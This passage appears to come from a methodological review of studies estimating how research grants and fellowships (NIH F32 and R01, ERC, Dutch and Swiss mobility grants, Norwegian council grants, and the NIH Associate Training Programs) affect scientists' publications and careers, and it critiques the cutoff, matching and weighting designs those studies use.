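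The R01 did worse on this check. Grant winners appeared to have published 5.5 fewer papers in the previous ten years than comparable applicants without the grant, a statistically significant difference against an average of about 25. Without adjustment for background, the estimated effect of the grant was −2.3 publications. Jacob and Lefgren therefore treat the cutoff estimate as a lower bound and the ordinary regression as an upper bound. This is sensible, but it means the 7% figure for R01s depends mostly on statistical adjustment and only weakly on the cutoff.

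The working paper became two journal articles in 2011, with the same main results. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) reports about one additional publication, a 20% increase, for the F32. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011) reports one additional publication, a 7% increase, for the R01.

### What rejected applicants did for money

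Surprisingly, $1.7 million produces only about one more paper in five years. One explanation is that extra money does little for researchers near the cutoff, most of whom already publish a lot. Another is that rejected researchers find money elsewhere. Jacob and Lefgren describe a market in which many funders want to support the most productive research and know who already has grants, so a good researcher whom NIH turns down is attractive to other funders. Rejected researchers would replace less of the money if NIH valued a field that other funders neglected, or knew something about an applicant that other funders did not.

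To see whether this happened, they selected about 500 R01 applicants at three large institutes and recorded the funding acknowledged in two papers that each applicant published three to five years after applying. Winning the R01 raised the share of papers that acknowledged NIH money by 18 percentage points, from 57%, but raised the share that acknowledged any funding by only 1 point, from 82%, with a standard error of 4 points. The average paper listed about two and a half funding sources, so when one author was denied a grant, the co-authors' grants could often cover the work. R01 winners also received about $22,000 less from the National Science Foundation, another large US funder, but this is a tiny fraction of the value of an R01.

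This evidence is suggestive but limited. The sample was too small for a cutoff comparison, so the figures come from ordinary regression. Acknowledgements list funding sources but not amounts, and projects abandoned for lack of money produce no papers to examine. Rejected applicants evidently had some funding for the work they published, but they may still have had much less than successful applicants.

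Substitution also affects what a cutoff study of a fellowship can estimate, because the study compares the award with whatever near-miss applicants do instead. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career in Federally Funded Biomedical Research* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) lists the usual options for a rejected F32 applicant: a job on a mentor's grant, a place on a university's training grant, a foundation fellowship, another application, or leaving academic research. The F32 estimate is therefore closer to the value of having one's own fellowship instead of working on someone else's grant than to the value of postdoctoral training itself.

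The effect on the field could be larger than the effect on the fellows. Suppose a near-miss applicant takes a foundation fellowship that would otherwise have gone to a third person, who then leaves research. The near-miss applicant does about as well as the narrow winner, so the estimated effect is small, even though one more F32 would have kept another researcher in the field. Jacob and Lefgren therefore warn that a small effect on marginal applicants doesn't mean that NIH funding as a whole achieves little.

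### Staff discretion after peer review

Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, examined how NIH awards F32s, using applications from 1996 to 2008 and interviews with staff at four institutes. Outside experts score the application. Institute staff then read the whole file, including the reviewers' summary, and consider the training environment and the institute's research priorities. Programme officers argue for their preferred candidates at a meeting, the group makes recommendations, and the director or a delegate decides. The budget office checks that there is enough money.

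Ginther and Heggeness compared the actual awards in each funding round with the awards the institute would have made by following the scores. They called applicants "reached" if staff funded them despite a score too weak for an award, and "skipped" if staff passed them over despite a qualifying score. The sizes of their comparison groups imply about 1,270 people in each category, out of roughly 14,300 applicants. The sample excludes the worst-scoring 40% of each round, who almost never got funding.

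Four or more years after applying, reached applicants were 4.7 percentage points less likely than skipped applicants to have won an R01, the usual sign in biomedicine that someone has become an independent researcher. If staff could spot talent that reviewers had missed, the reached applicants should have done better, especially since they also had the fellowship. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that peer review identifies future independent scientists better than staff discretion does.

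The finding is less secure than the abstract suggests. With a different matching method, the gap shrank to 3.1 points, with a standard error of 2.2, and was no longer statistically significant. Skipped applicants may also have done well because they already had good alternatives. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, one of the largest institutes, has said that it takes an applicant's other research support into account, so staff may have skipped people who had such support. Others may have declined the award for a better offer.

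Even if the finding is right, it concerns who succeeds, not who gains most from a fellowship. The job-training studies showed that these can be different people. Reached applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to win an R01 than lower-scoring applicants who got no fellowship, so staff may have been choosing people for whom the award made a difference. The comparison cannot settle this, because staff presumably reached for candidates who impressed them, and those candidates might have done better even without the award.

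Other evidence suggests that small differences in score mean little. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) re-examined 102,740 funded grants that had ranked in the top 20% and found that their scores were a poor guide to which would be most productive. This gives some support to the assumption in cutoff studies that applicants just above and just below the cutoff are similar.

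### Whether discretion rules out a cutoff study

Ginther and Heggeness warn that regression discontinuity is the wrong method for awards like the F32. Only 37.5% of the 701 funding rounds they examined followed the scores exactly, and these were mostly small rounds with 10.7% of the applicants. They regarded a fuzzy design as acceptable if staff had funded or passed over fewer than 10% of a round's applicants out of score order, but even then only 47.9% of applicants were in suitable rounds. Discretion was less common than these figures suggest, because a single exception disqualifies a round from the strict category. About one in eight F32 applicants received a decision that went against the order of scores, according to Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*.

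The score alone clearly does not decide who gets the award, but only a sharp design requires it to. A fuzzy design requires average potential outcomes to change smoothly at the cutoff, and staff do not violate that condition by using discretion after scoring. If they fund the most promising near miss, she still counts as a near miss because the analysis groups people by score, not by award. Jacob and Lefgren make the same point about funding out of order. Discretion shrinks the first stage and so reduces precision, but a jump of 34 points is easily large enough to work with. The 10% limit is a rule of thumb that Ginther and Heggeness chose and is not part of the theory of fuzzy designs.

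Ginther and Heggeness also point out that the cutoff can move, because institutes shift money between funding rounds and between programmes depending on who has applied. Suppose an institute plans ten awards, notices an outstanding candidate in 11th place, and finds the money for one more. A researcher who reconstructs the cutoff from the number of awards will place it at 11th, and the candidate will count as a narrow winner because staff expected her to do well. Average potential outcomes then jump at the reconstructed cutoff even if the fellowship has no effect, and a fuzzy design cannot correct for that.

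A moving cutoff biases the comparison only if the institute moves it for particular applicants close to the line. If the institute makes an extra award because the whole round was strong, the near misses come from the same strong round, so the comparison is still fair. Ginther and Heggeness had no records of the actual budget lines, so they could not show how often the line moved for particular applicants. In Jacob and Lefgren's check, F32 winners had slightly better publication records, which is consistent with this happening sometimes but could also be due to chance. A funder could avoid the problem by fixing and recording the number of awards before anyone sees the scores.

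Heggeness and colleagues (2018) add that Jacob and Lefgren used one cutoff per institute per year, although institutes decide in several rounds. If the cutoff was 150 in one round and 170 in another, a single cutoff of 160 puts some applicants on the wrong side. This makes the jump in the chance of an award at the cutoff less sharp and the estimate less precise, but it does not by itself bias the estimate in the winners' favour.

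Ginther, Heggeness and their co-authors prefer matching, which compares fellows with rejected applicants who have similar recorded characteristics. Matching assumes selection on observables, meaning that admitted and rejected applicants with the same recorded background are otherwise alike. They defend this assumption by arguing that the institutes also could not see whatever is missing from the data. But they report from their own interviews that staff read the full application, which contains much more than the age, degree, field and score in the data. Staff discretion over awards is therefore a more direct problem for matching than for a fuzzy cutoff design. Researchers have also used statistical adjustment to study the NIH Associate Training Programs for young physicians.

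### Papers and later independence

Jacob and Lefgren also estimated the F32's effect on the chance of having any NIH funding six to ten years after the application. They did this because an extra paper within five years does not show that someone has become an independent researcher, especially since the fellowship can take up three of those years. Ordinary adjustment gave an increase of 4 percentage points, and the cutoff method gave an increase of less than 1 point. The cutoff estimate has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, so it is consistent with a substantial benefit or with none. The average amount of later NIH funding did not rise.

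Heggeness and colleagues matched about 13,700 F32 applicants and followed their NIH grants until 2015. Among applicants with competitive scores, 20.4% of fellows and 12.2% of the others later won an R01. Matching reduced this 8.2-point difference to between 2.6 and 4.6 percentage points. At that rate, NIH gets one additional R01 winner for every 22 to 38 fellowships. The 2018 version of the study reported a larger effect of 4.6 to 6.1 points, partly because it gave more weight to a method that could not account for the review score.

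Even the lower range may be too high. Matching on the review score alone gave an estimate of 2.6 points, and adding age, sex, ethnicity, degree and other characteristics raised it to 4.6. Better adjustment would more often reduce an estimate like this. The estimate probably rose because the score counted for less in choosing each pair when there were so many characteristics to match, and fellows had much better scores than the applicants who missed out. Restricting the comparison to applicants at the same institute in the same year, then matching on score alone, gave an effect of 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.0. The evidence for an effect on independence is therefore weaker than that for an effect on papers, although an increase of a few points remains plausible.

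If the effect is real, much of it probably comes from fellows being more likely to apply for later grants. About 42% of fellows later applied for a major NIH research grant, compared with 29% of the others. Success rates among those who applied were much closer, at roughly 63% and 57%. In the matched comparisons, too, fellows were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to apply at least once. The fellowship may keep people in research. It may also make fellows familiar with NIH, so that they return there for funding, while equally independent scientists run their laboratories on foundation or company money, which these data do not record.

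## Cutoff studies of ERC grants and European mobility fellowships

The NIH evidence comes from biomedicine, and its counts of papers stop five years after the application. The European Research Council (ERC) runs Europe's largest competitive grant scheme and funds every discipline. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) tracks, for up to nine years, people who applied between 2007 and 2013. It covers applicants for Starting Grants, which go to early-career researchers, and Advanced Grants, which go to established ones. The grants typically last five years, so the study could look for benefits that appear only after the funding ends.

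The ERC selects in two steps. A panel of senior researchers first reads a short proposal and the applicant's record, and lets about 30% of applicants through. Outside specialists then help the panel assess and rank the full proposals, and the ERC funds them in rank order until the panel's budget runs out. About half of the ranked proposals get funded. Ghirelli and colleagues used the rank as the selection score and the last funded place as the cutoff. Each type of grant had 25 panels a year, so they measured each applicant's distance from the relevant panel's cutoff and pooled the lists, adjusting for panel and year. They left out everyone rejected at the first step, so the near misses all came from the 30% or so who had passed it.

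The final sample contains 6,777 applications, of which 3,683 won. The outcomes come from Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and include the number of articles, the number in the top 1% and top 10% of journals, citations relative to similar papers, and the h-index. An h-index of 20 means that a researcher has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

### No visible gain at the ERC cutoff

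Narrow winners did not do significantly better than near misses on any of these measures, in any year up to the ninth, for either type of grant. When Ghirelli and colleagues divided the applicants into 11 fields, they found one exception, a gain in publications and h-index for Starting Grants in physics. This is weak evidence, because 22 combinations of field and grant, with five outcomes each, make 110 comparisons, and about five of them would look significant by chance.

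The paper plots its confidence intervals for these results without printing the numbers. The chart of total articles has a scale from about −10 to 15 for Starting Grants and from −80 to 0 for Advanced Grants, so the estimates are very imprecise. The printed standard errors are for outcomes from before the award, which the grant could not have affected. For Starting Grants, the apparent effect on earlier publications was 0.8, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 5.3. The interval nine years later is probably wider, because differences between researchers' totals grow over time. Even at the earlier precision, the minimum detectable effect (the smallest true effect that a study would find with 80% probability at the 5% significance level) would be about 6 papers. The study would therefore be unlikely to detect a gain like the one extra paper that Jacob and Lefgren found for the F32. Ghirelli and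 colleagues take their results to suggest that the grant makes no difference to scientific impact near the threshold, but the data are also consistent with moderate effects in either direction.

A test detected no bunching at the cutoff, but that test is uninformative for ranks. Comparing the earlier characteristics of narrow winners and near misses is a more useful check. Narrow winners of Starting Grants had published their first paper 1.8 years earlier than near misses, but this was the only significant difference in 18 comparisons and could easily be chance.

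A bigger concern is that when a rejected applicant won an ERC grant in a later year, Ghirelli and colleagues removed the earlier rejection from the comparison group. They removed 720 rejections this way, about 19% of the total. The remaining near misses are probably weaker than near misses as a whole, which makes the winners look better. This cannot explain a null result, but it would inflate a positive one. Keeping these applicants and using a fuzzy design, as Jacob and Lefgren did for the R01, would have avoided the problem.

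Winners' later papers acknowledged more EU funds than those of near misses, but the ERC grant is itself an EU fund, so winners should be ahead by about one even if they never win anything else. Ghirelli and colleagues point this out but do not report testing whether the gap exceeds one. The gap therefore may not mean that success leads to further success, a pattern researchers have reported for Dutch early-career grants. The total number of funds from all sources did not differ significantly between the two groups. Near misses apparently found other money, as rejected NIH applicants did, although the data show the number of funds rather than their value and include co-authors' funds.

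### A second analysis using trends

Ghirelli and colleagues also compared how the output of the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (winners' output after − before) − (rejected applicants' output after − before)

This analysis also includes the top-ranked winners, whom the cutoff comparison leaves out. It compares winners with the better-ranked half of each panel's rejected applicants.

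Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends rather than continuity at the cutoff. Without the grant, winners' average output would have changed by as much as that of the rejected applicants. Winners can have higher output to begin with, because subtracting each group's earlier output removes a fixed gap, but the estimate is biased if anything other than the grant makes their output grow faster. Ghirelli and colleagues checked the five years before the application and found that the two groups' output had mostly moved in parallel, at least after adjusting for earlier publications.

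This method showed that, by the ninth year, Advanced Grant holders had more publications and more articles in the top 10% of journals, and Starting Grant holders had more articles in the top 1% of journals and a higher h-index. Output gains appeared in chemistry, medicine, universe and earth sciences, and two groups of social sciences and humanities.

When Ghirelli and colleagues split the winners by rank, the upper half gained significantly in both output and h-index, while the lower half gained significantly only in EU funding. They conclude that top-ranked winners drive the gains in the five fields. But the split pooled all fields, so it does not show this for any particular one. A significant result for one half and an insignificant result for the other also do not establish that the two effects differ, and the paper does not report a direct test of the difference.

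Parallel trends before the award do not prove that the effect on top-ranked winners is causal, although the paper argues that they do. Panels try to give the highest ranks to people with the most promising new projects. If they are any good at this, top-ranked winners would have started publishing more even without the grant, and their earlier publications would not show it in advance. The outcomes are also running totals, so small differences accumulate. Suppose both groups published five papers a year before applying, and without the grant winners would have risen to 5.5 a year while rejected applicants stayed at five. By the ninth year, the estimated effect would include 4.5 papers that the grant did not cause. Removing the rejected applicants who later won adds to the bias, although it cannot explain why top-ranked winners did better than other winners, since both were compared with the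 same group.

### The marginal winner and the average winner

The two ERC results could both be right. Suppose a programme makes 100 awards, and the effect falls steadily from 4 extra papers for the top-ranked winner to none for the last. Winners would gain 2 papers each on average, or 200 in total, but a perfect cutoff study would find no effect because it estimates the effect only at the cutoff. Withdrawing the ten lowest-ranked awards would lose about 2 of those 200 papers.

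A cutoff estimate can help a funder decide whether to make slightly more or fewer awards, but it does not support a large expansion, which would reach people well below the present cutoff. The ERC already funds about half of each list, so doubling its awards would mean funding nearly everyone on it.

The funder cannot determine from a cutoff estimate whether the programme should exist. Closing the ERC would affect every winner, including the highest-ranked, and change the prospects of the applicants it now rejects. Near misses can find other funding partly because the winners don't need it. Without the ERC, thousands of researchers who now win its grants would compete with them for national grants, and both groups might do worse than near misses do now.

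Entering a competition may also affect applicants who lose. Ghirelli and colleagues cite Ayoubi and colleagues' study of a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary work, which found that applicants' publications rose by 43% whether or not they won. If applying has this effect, it raises output on both sides of the cutoff, so comparing the two sides cannot detect it.

The marginal effect can also be larger than the average effect. Top-ranked applicants tend to have the best alternatives, so a fellowship may change their careers least. Whether the marginal effect is larger or smaller than the average matters a great deal if a few exceptional people account for most of a programme's value, as some argue for AI safety fellowships.

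### Estimating effects away from the cutoff

The economists Joshua Angrist and Miikka Rokkanen proposed a way to estimate effects on higher-ranked applicants in a 2015 study of selective public schools in Boston. The difficulty is that the programme admits all of its top-ranked applicants, so nobody sees how they would do without it. Angrist and Rokkanen use rejected applicants with the same background as stand-ins. In Boston, background mainly meant earlier test scores. Writing X for background and S for the selection score, they assume

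E[Y0 | S, X] = E[Y0 | X] and E[Y1 | S, X] = E[Y1 | X]

Among applicants with the same background, the score does not predict how well they would do on average, with or without the programme.

Suppose winners with strong earlier records publish 23 papers and rejected applicants with equally strong records publish 20. Among people with modest records, winners publish 13 and rejected applicants publish 12. The effect of winning is 3 papers for people with strong records and 1 for people with modest ones. If 80% of top-ranked winners have strong records, their average effect is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 papers. If only 40% of winners just above the cutoff have strong records, their average effect is 1.8 papers.

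Researchers can test part of the assumption. Among rejected applicants with similar backgrounds, a higher score should not predict better outcomes, and the same should hold among winners. The assumption passed this test for ninth-grade applicants in Boston, and the estimated effects well above the cutoff differed little from those at the cutoff.

The method relies on selection on observables, an assumption that a cutoff comparison is meant to avoid. The test can only check Y0, the outcome without a fellowship, among rejected applicants, while the estimate needs Y0 for people at the top of the list. The method also requires some rejected applicants with records as good as those of the top winners, and a selective programme may have hardly any. The main problem for fellowships is that the assumption is false if the committee learns something useful from interviews or proposals, so it is most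 plausible when the committee adds no information to the applicants' recorded backgrounds.

### Two fellowships for working abroad

Mobility grants, which pay young researchers to spend a year or more at a foreign institution, resemble fellowships more closely than ERC grants do. The Dutch Rubicon grant pays for up to two years abroad, and researchers must apply within a year of finishing their doctorate. In *Getting off to a flying start?* (2022), Non, van Honk and colleagues studied applications from 2005 to 2013. In each round, committees for three broad disciplines scored the applicants, and the Dutch Research Council funded the best until the money ran out. This gave a sharp design with 74 cutoffs. The main comparison covers 873 people within about four ranks of a cutoff, of whom 375 won a grant.

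The Swiss fellowship lasts up to three years and requires at least one year of postdoctoral research. Baruffaldi, Marino and Visentin (2020), in *Money to move*, studied 1,132 applicants from 2003 to 2011. Committees graded applications on a seven-point scale. The chance of an award rose from about 11% at the grade just below the cutoff to 78% at the grade just above, so the design is fuzzy. Only 280 applicants had one of those two grades, so the main estimates depend on fitting straight lines through the results for other grades.

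The table shows the effects over five years. The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of each estimate.

| Outcome | Average without the award | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch grant: publications | 9.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| Dutch grant: stopped publishing | 14% | −1 point | −9 to 7 points |
| Dutch grant: journal citation score, adjusted for field | 1.59 | −0.05 | −0.29 to 0.18 |
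| Dutch grant: new co-authors | 22 | −0.5 | −6.7 to 5.8 |
| Swiss grant: publications | 9.4 | 3.8 | −1.5 to 9.2 |
| Swiss grant: average journal impact factor | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 to 2.5 |
| Swiss grant: professor in the fifth year | 27% | −7 points | −22 to 9 points |
| Swiss grant: share of co-authors who were new | 40% | 21 points | 6 to 36 points |

Non and colleagues found no significant effect on any outcome in their main analysis. Baruffaldi and colleagues found that award holders published in better journals and worked with more new people, but found no significant effect on the number of papers or on careers. The Swiss grant they studied also increased the chance of being abroad in the first year by 47 percentage points. The increase was not larger because 46% of the applicants without an award were abroad anyway.

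### Whether the null results exclude a useful effect

"No significant effect" means only that the confidence interval includes zero. To tell whether a null result rules out a useful effect, a funder has to decide how large an effect would justify the cost and check whether the interval includes it. The estimate for the Dutch grant is one extra paper in five years, almost the same as the NIH estimate for the F32. The Dutch result counts as null and the NIH result as positive because their margins of error are about 2 papers and 0.8 papers, respectively. The Dutch result does rule out an increase of much more than 30%, while the Swiss result is too imprecise to rule out even a near doubling.

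For a fellowship meant to keep people in research, recipients' careers matter more than their papers. Reducing the share who stop publishing from 14% to 9% would keep one more researcher for every 20 awards, which many funders would consider worthwhile. The interval from the Dutch study includes both this benefit and an equally large harm.

Non and colleagues' other estimates for this outcome are inconclusive. Without adjustment for earlier records, the estimated reduction was 6 points rather than 1, though the adjustment also dropped 77 people with no earlier citation score, which may explain some of the difference. With a wider bandwidth and no adjustment, the reduction was 6.5 points and highly significant. However, award holders were 5 points less likely to have published anything after 2017, with a standard error of 6.

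Non and colleagues also excluded 59 people who turned the grant down. Some of them probably had better offers, and nobody can identify the rejected applicants who would also have declined. Excluding such people only from the group offered grants makes the grant look slightly worse than it is. A fuzzy design would keep those who declined and account for only about 91% accepting.

The Swiss results on careers are even less informative about whether the grant works, because two reasonable methods gave estimates in opposite directions. Baruffaldi and colleagues also used local randomisation to compare the 280 people at the two grades around the cutoff directly, and the estimates behind both null results changed sign. Applicants just above the cutoff published 1.9 fewer papers than those just below and were 10 percentage points more likely to be professors, but neither difference was statistically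 significant.

The results on journal quality are harder to reconcile. The Swiss grant appears to raise the average impact factor by about half, and the lower end of the interval is a 9% rise. The Dutch interval runs from a fall of 18% to a rise of 11%. Non and colleagues suggest that the Swiss grant may be more useful because it is longer and comes slightly later in a career. The measures also differ. Impact factors vary widely between fields, and the Swiss measure does not correct for this, although the analysis adjusts for the committee that assessed each applicant. The Swiss averages also cover all applicants, including the 232 who had no publications when they applied. People without papers presumably count as zero, so a grant that leads someone to publish at all would appear to improve quality.

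Baruffaldi and colleagues argue that moving abroad matters more than the money, because the gains came mainly from people who had never held a mobility grant. The results for new co-authors fit this argument, with an increase of 35 points for first-time recipients and 2 points for the others. The results for journal quality do not, because the estimates for the two groups were nearly equal, at 1.26 and 1.24, and differed mainly in that the second was less precise.

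The Dutch data also allow a rough version of Angrist and Rokkanen's test. Among rejected applicants, after adjustment for background, each step up in rank was associated with 0.15 more papers (standard error 0.31). This is consistent with rank adding nothing, but the true figure could be as high as 0.75. Over four ranks that would amount to 3 papers, about the largest effect the grant itself could plausibly have. With samples of this size, a programme could pass the test even if the assumption were badly wrong.

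### A larger effect in Norway

In *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023) report a much larger benefit. They used 13,474 applications to the Research Council of Norway from 2012 to 2018 and a fuzzy design in which crossing the cutoff raised the chance of funding by 23 percentage points. A grant added 5.1 articles in the second to fourth years after the application, with an interval from 1.2 to 9.1. Unfunded applicants averaged 9.1 articles.

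Adda and colleagues plausibly suggest that the effect is large because the council is Norway's main research funder, so rejected applicants have few alternatives. They cite Ina Ganguli's 2017 study of emergency grants to Soviet scientists after the collapse of the USSR, which found that the grants more than doubled publications. Other funding had almost disappeared, so scientists who didn't get a grant had much worse alternatives than rejected applicants in the Netherlands or the United States.

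However, the Norwegian estimate depends on comparing people who applied in different years. Adjusting for the year of application reduces it to 1.2 articles, with an interval from −2.5 to 5.0. Adda and colleagues prefer the larger estimate, but the adjusted one is more credible because both publication rates and the chance of funding can change between years. For the 2014 applicants alone, they again found a gain of 5.1 articles at the same bandwidth, but the interval ran from −2.8 to 12.9.

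Adda and colleagues did not have complete records of which panel assessed each application, so they estimated a cutoff for each programme and year, usually the grade that 15% of funded applications fell below. These estimates carry the same risks as Jacob and Lefgren's reconstructed cutoffs.

Two other estimates in the paper are smaller. An ordinary regression that adjusts for grades, earlier output and year gives 1.5 extra articles, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.3. Among applications that received a grade of 6 out of 7, funded applicants published 1.2 more articles than similar unfunded ones, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.2. A gain of 1 to 1.5 articles is therefore a more reasonable reading of the Norwegian data than a gain of 5, but the evidence for it comes mostly from statistical adjustment rather than the cutoff.

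## Near-miss comparisons that adjust for applicants' backgrounds

The more believable Norwegian estimates came mainly from adjusting for applicants' earlier records. For many programmes researchers have no alternative, because nobody scored the applicants, the scores are lost, or the final choice followed interviews that left no record. If they still have a list of finalists, a record of who took part and some facts about each person's background, they can compare participants with rejected finalists and adjust for the recorded differences. Without scores they cannot tell how narrowly a finalist missed, so the comparison group mixes near misses with people who were never close to getting in.

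### The NIH Associate Training Programs

*Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) studies a programme that brought recent medical graduates to the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, for two or three years of research under an NIH investigator. The programme began with about 15 people in 1953 and peaked at 229 in 1973. For many participants this was their first serious research, so the programme resembles a short, mentored fellowship more closely than the F32 or an ERC grant does. It also counted as military service, which made it extremely popular during the Vietnam War.

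Applicants sent in transcripts, references and publications during their last year of medical school. NIH used these documents for a first screen and then invited a small number of people to interview with particular laboratories. It kept an index card for everyone who reached this stage. Historians thought that the cards of people who did not attend no longer existed, until an NIH archivist found boxes of them at the National Archives in 2015. The cards gave Azoulay and colleagues a sample of 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. (They left out the few women, who were not subject to the draft.)

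An earlier evaluation by Khot and colleagues in 2011 compared alumni with a random sample of medical school faculty and found that alumni were twice as likely to become department chairs. Everyone in that sample already had an academic job, so the comparison could not show whether the programme led people into research. The rejected finalists are a much better comparison group for this because they had all wanted to join and had passed the first screen.

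Azoulay and colleagues used medical licences, CVs, obituaries and similar sources to trace each man's career until 2017, when the youngest applicant was 65. They lost track of only 13 people. Most of the non-attendees had trained elsewhere, often with some research, and only one seems to have served in Vietnam. Attendees trained for only about six months longer overall. The study therefore estimates the effect of training at NIH rather than elsewhere, which is smaller than the effect of research training compared with none.

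### How the weighting works

The adjustment relies on selection on observables. With X again standing for recorded background, the assumption for the outcome without the programme is

E[Y0 | attended, X] = E[Y0 | did not attend, X]

and the same must hold for Y1 if the aim is to estimate the average effect on all applicants. There must also be some attendees and some non-attendees with every kind of background, a condition called common support.

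The analyst first uses each applicant's background to estimate p, the applicant's probability of attending. Azoulay and colleagues had 372 possible predictors, including age, graduation year, medical school, planned internship hospital, publications, membership of an honours society and the number of NIH institutes applied to. An ordinary regression with so many predictors would partly fit chance patterns in the data, so they used the lasso, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little. It kept about 150.

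Next, each attendee gets a weight of 1/p and each non-attendee a weight of 1/(1 − p). If similar men each had a 25% chance of attending, one who attended counts as four people, because he also represents three who did not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' weighted averages.

Suppose 100 applicants have strong records and 100 have weak ones, and the programme takes 80 of the strong and 40 of the weak. Among the strong, 70% of attendees and 50% of non-attendees go into research. Among the weak, the figures are 40% and 30%. In the raw data, 60% of attendees and 35% of non-attendees become researchers, a gap of 25 percentage points. After weighting, attendees and non-attendees each represent 100 strong and 100 weak applicants. The averages become 55% and 40%, and the gap falls to 15 points. To estimate the effect on attendees only, the analyst counts each attendee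 once and gives each non-attendee a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of attending for an applicant with that record. The estimate is then about 17 points, because the programme took more of the strong applicants, who gain more in this example.

Weighting made the two NIH groups look alike. Attendees had averaged 1.0 publications before applying, and non-attendees 0.6. The honours society included 38% of attendees and 26% of non-attendees. After weighting, both groups averaged about 0.85 publications, and 33% of attendees and 31% of non-attendees belonged to the society.

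For most long-run outcomes, Azoulay and colleagues multiplied their first weight by a second, based on the probability of leaving research straight after training. They wanted to avoid comparing full-time researchers with doctors whose jobs gave them no chance to publish. This is questionable, because keeping people in research is one way the programme could raise their output. In practice it makes little difference, as the estimated increase in publications is 64% with the second weight and 69% without it.

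### Effects on careers, output and style of research

The intervals in the table cover sampling error only. They assume that the adjustment has removed all of the selection.

| Outcome after training | Attended | Did not attend | Effect after weighting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | 17 points | 13 to 21 points |
| Last job in research | 52% | 30% | 19 points | 13 to 25 points |
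| Publications | 78 | 37 | 64% more | 41% to 91% |
| Citations | 5,131 | 1,988 | 78% more | 44% to 119% |
| NIH grants | $12.4 million | $4.5 million | 85% more | 10% to 210% |
| Trainees who later won an R01 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 62% more | 6% to 147% |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 4.9 points |

The programme raised participants' odds of choosing a research job by a factor of 2.17, which the paper's abstract describes as making them twice as likely to choose one. The probability itself rose by about a third, from about 52% without the programme to 69% with it. That is still a very large effect for two or three years of training. The "elite" are people who won a Nobel Prize or one of a few other major honours. All seven Nobel laureates in the sample had attended, but seven cases are weak evidence that the programme helped them win.

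Azoulay and colleagues classified papers by style of research, using the subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to them. Attendees published 120% more basic science papers, 54% more "translational" papers (which connect laboratory work to a disease) and 54% more clinical trials. The 12% increase in other clinical papers was not statistically significant. These figures cover only men who published after training, about 90% of attendees and 75% of non-attendees. If the programme led some men to publish who otherwise never would have, the published attendees and non-attendees are no longer quite comparable.

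### What the interviewers knew

Weighting cannot balance anything missing from the cards, and the transcripts, references and any interview notes are gone. Azoulay and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the interviewers couldn't tell who would become a great scientist. Officials who chose the participants later recalled how hard it was to choose among such well-qualified people. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife, a poet, had often complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary of the study, also attributes the final decisions more to the unpredictability of interviews than to hidden signs of aptitude.

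Research on interviews gives this some support. In 1979 a new law forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 students whom it had rejected after interviews, and they did as well as their classmates. But that result concerns how well people perform once admitted. The main outcome at NIH was whether people chose research at all, and an interviewer who is a poor judge of talent may still notice that a candidate has no interest in laboratory work. NIH's documents listed demonstrated interest in research among the grounds for selection. Interviewers also favoured applicants with better records, even though everyone had already passed a screen based on those records, so their choices were far from random.

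The draft makes this problem worse in one respect. About 21% of eligible male graduates applied in 1963, and by 1971 the share may have been close to 80%, although that figure comes from anecdotes. The larger pool included many men who would never otherwise have considered research, which is useful for learning whether a programme can change careers. However, motivation probably also varied much more than in a normal applicant pool, and the cards barely recorded it. The closest proxy is the number of institutes a man applied to. The draft also helps the comparison. There is no record of who received offers, but few men would have turned down a place when the alternative was the army, so most non-attendees had presumably been rejected.

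The draft lottery could not provide random variation in who attended, because doctors had already used educational deferments and were not part of it. Azoulay and colleagues checked this by matching applicants' birthdays to lottery numbers, and found that the numbers did not predict who attended.

The surviving cards for 1965 to 1969 also cover 959 attendees but only 78 non-attendees. Weighting makes those 78 men represent about a third of the whole sample, and nobody knows why their cards survived. The results for 1970 to 1972 are more trustworthy because they compare 690 attendees with 880 non-attendees. They are similar, with a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of men in research jobs and 77% more publications. Among the 468 men who applied from 1973 to 1975, as the draft was ending, the estimated increase was 14 percentage points for research jobs but only 15% for publications,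 with an interval for publications from a fall of 18% to a rise of 60%. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that good research training had become available elsewhere. Hidden differences in motivation may also have inflated the earlier estimates, and those differences may have shrunk once fewer men were applying to avoid the war.

### How much hidden selection the result could survive

A sensitivity analysis shows how strong the unrecorded differences would have to be to explain a result. Suppose that, without the programme, 75% of applicants who were keen on research would have started in a research job, compared with 35% of other applicants. For keenness alone to produce a 17-point gap, the share of keen applicants would have to be about 42 points higher among attendees than among non-attendees with the same records, for example 71% and 29%. The interviewers would have needed to be very good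 judges of motivation to produce such a large difference. A 20-point difference is more plausible and would account for 8 of the 17 points.

Azoulay and colleagues used a more formal method that the economist Emily Oster published in 2019. It uses the fall in the estimate when researchers add applicants' recorded background to the regression to predict how much further the estimate would fall if they could add the unrecorded factors too. For publications, selection on unrecorded factors would have to be 1.74 times as strong as selection on recorded ones to reduce the effect to zero. The figures for other outcomes ranged from 1.5 to 2.3, and Oster treats anything above 1 as reassuring.

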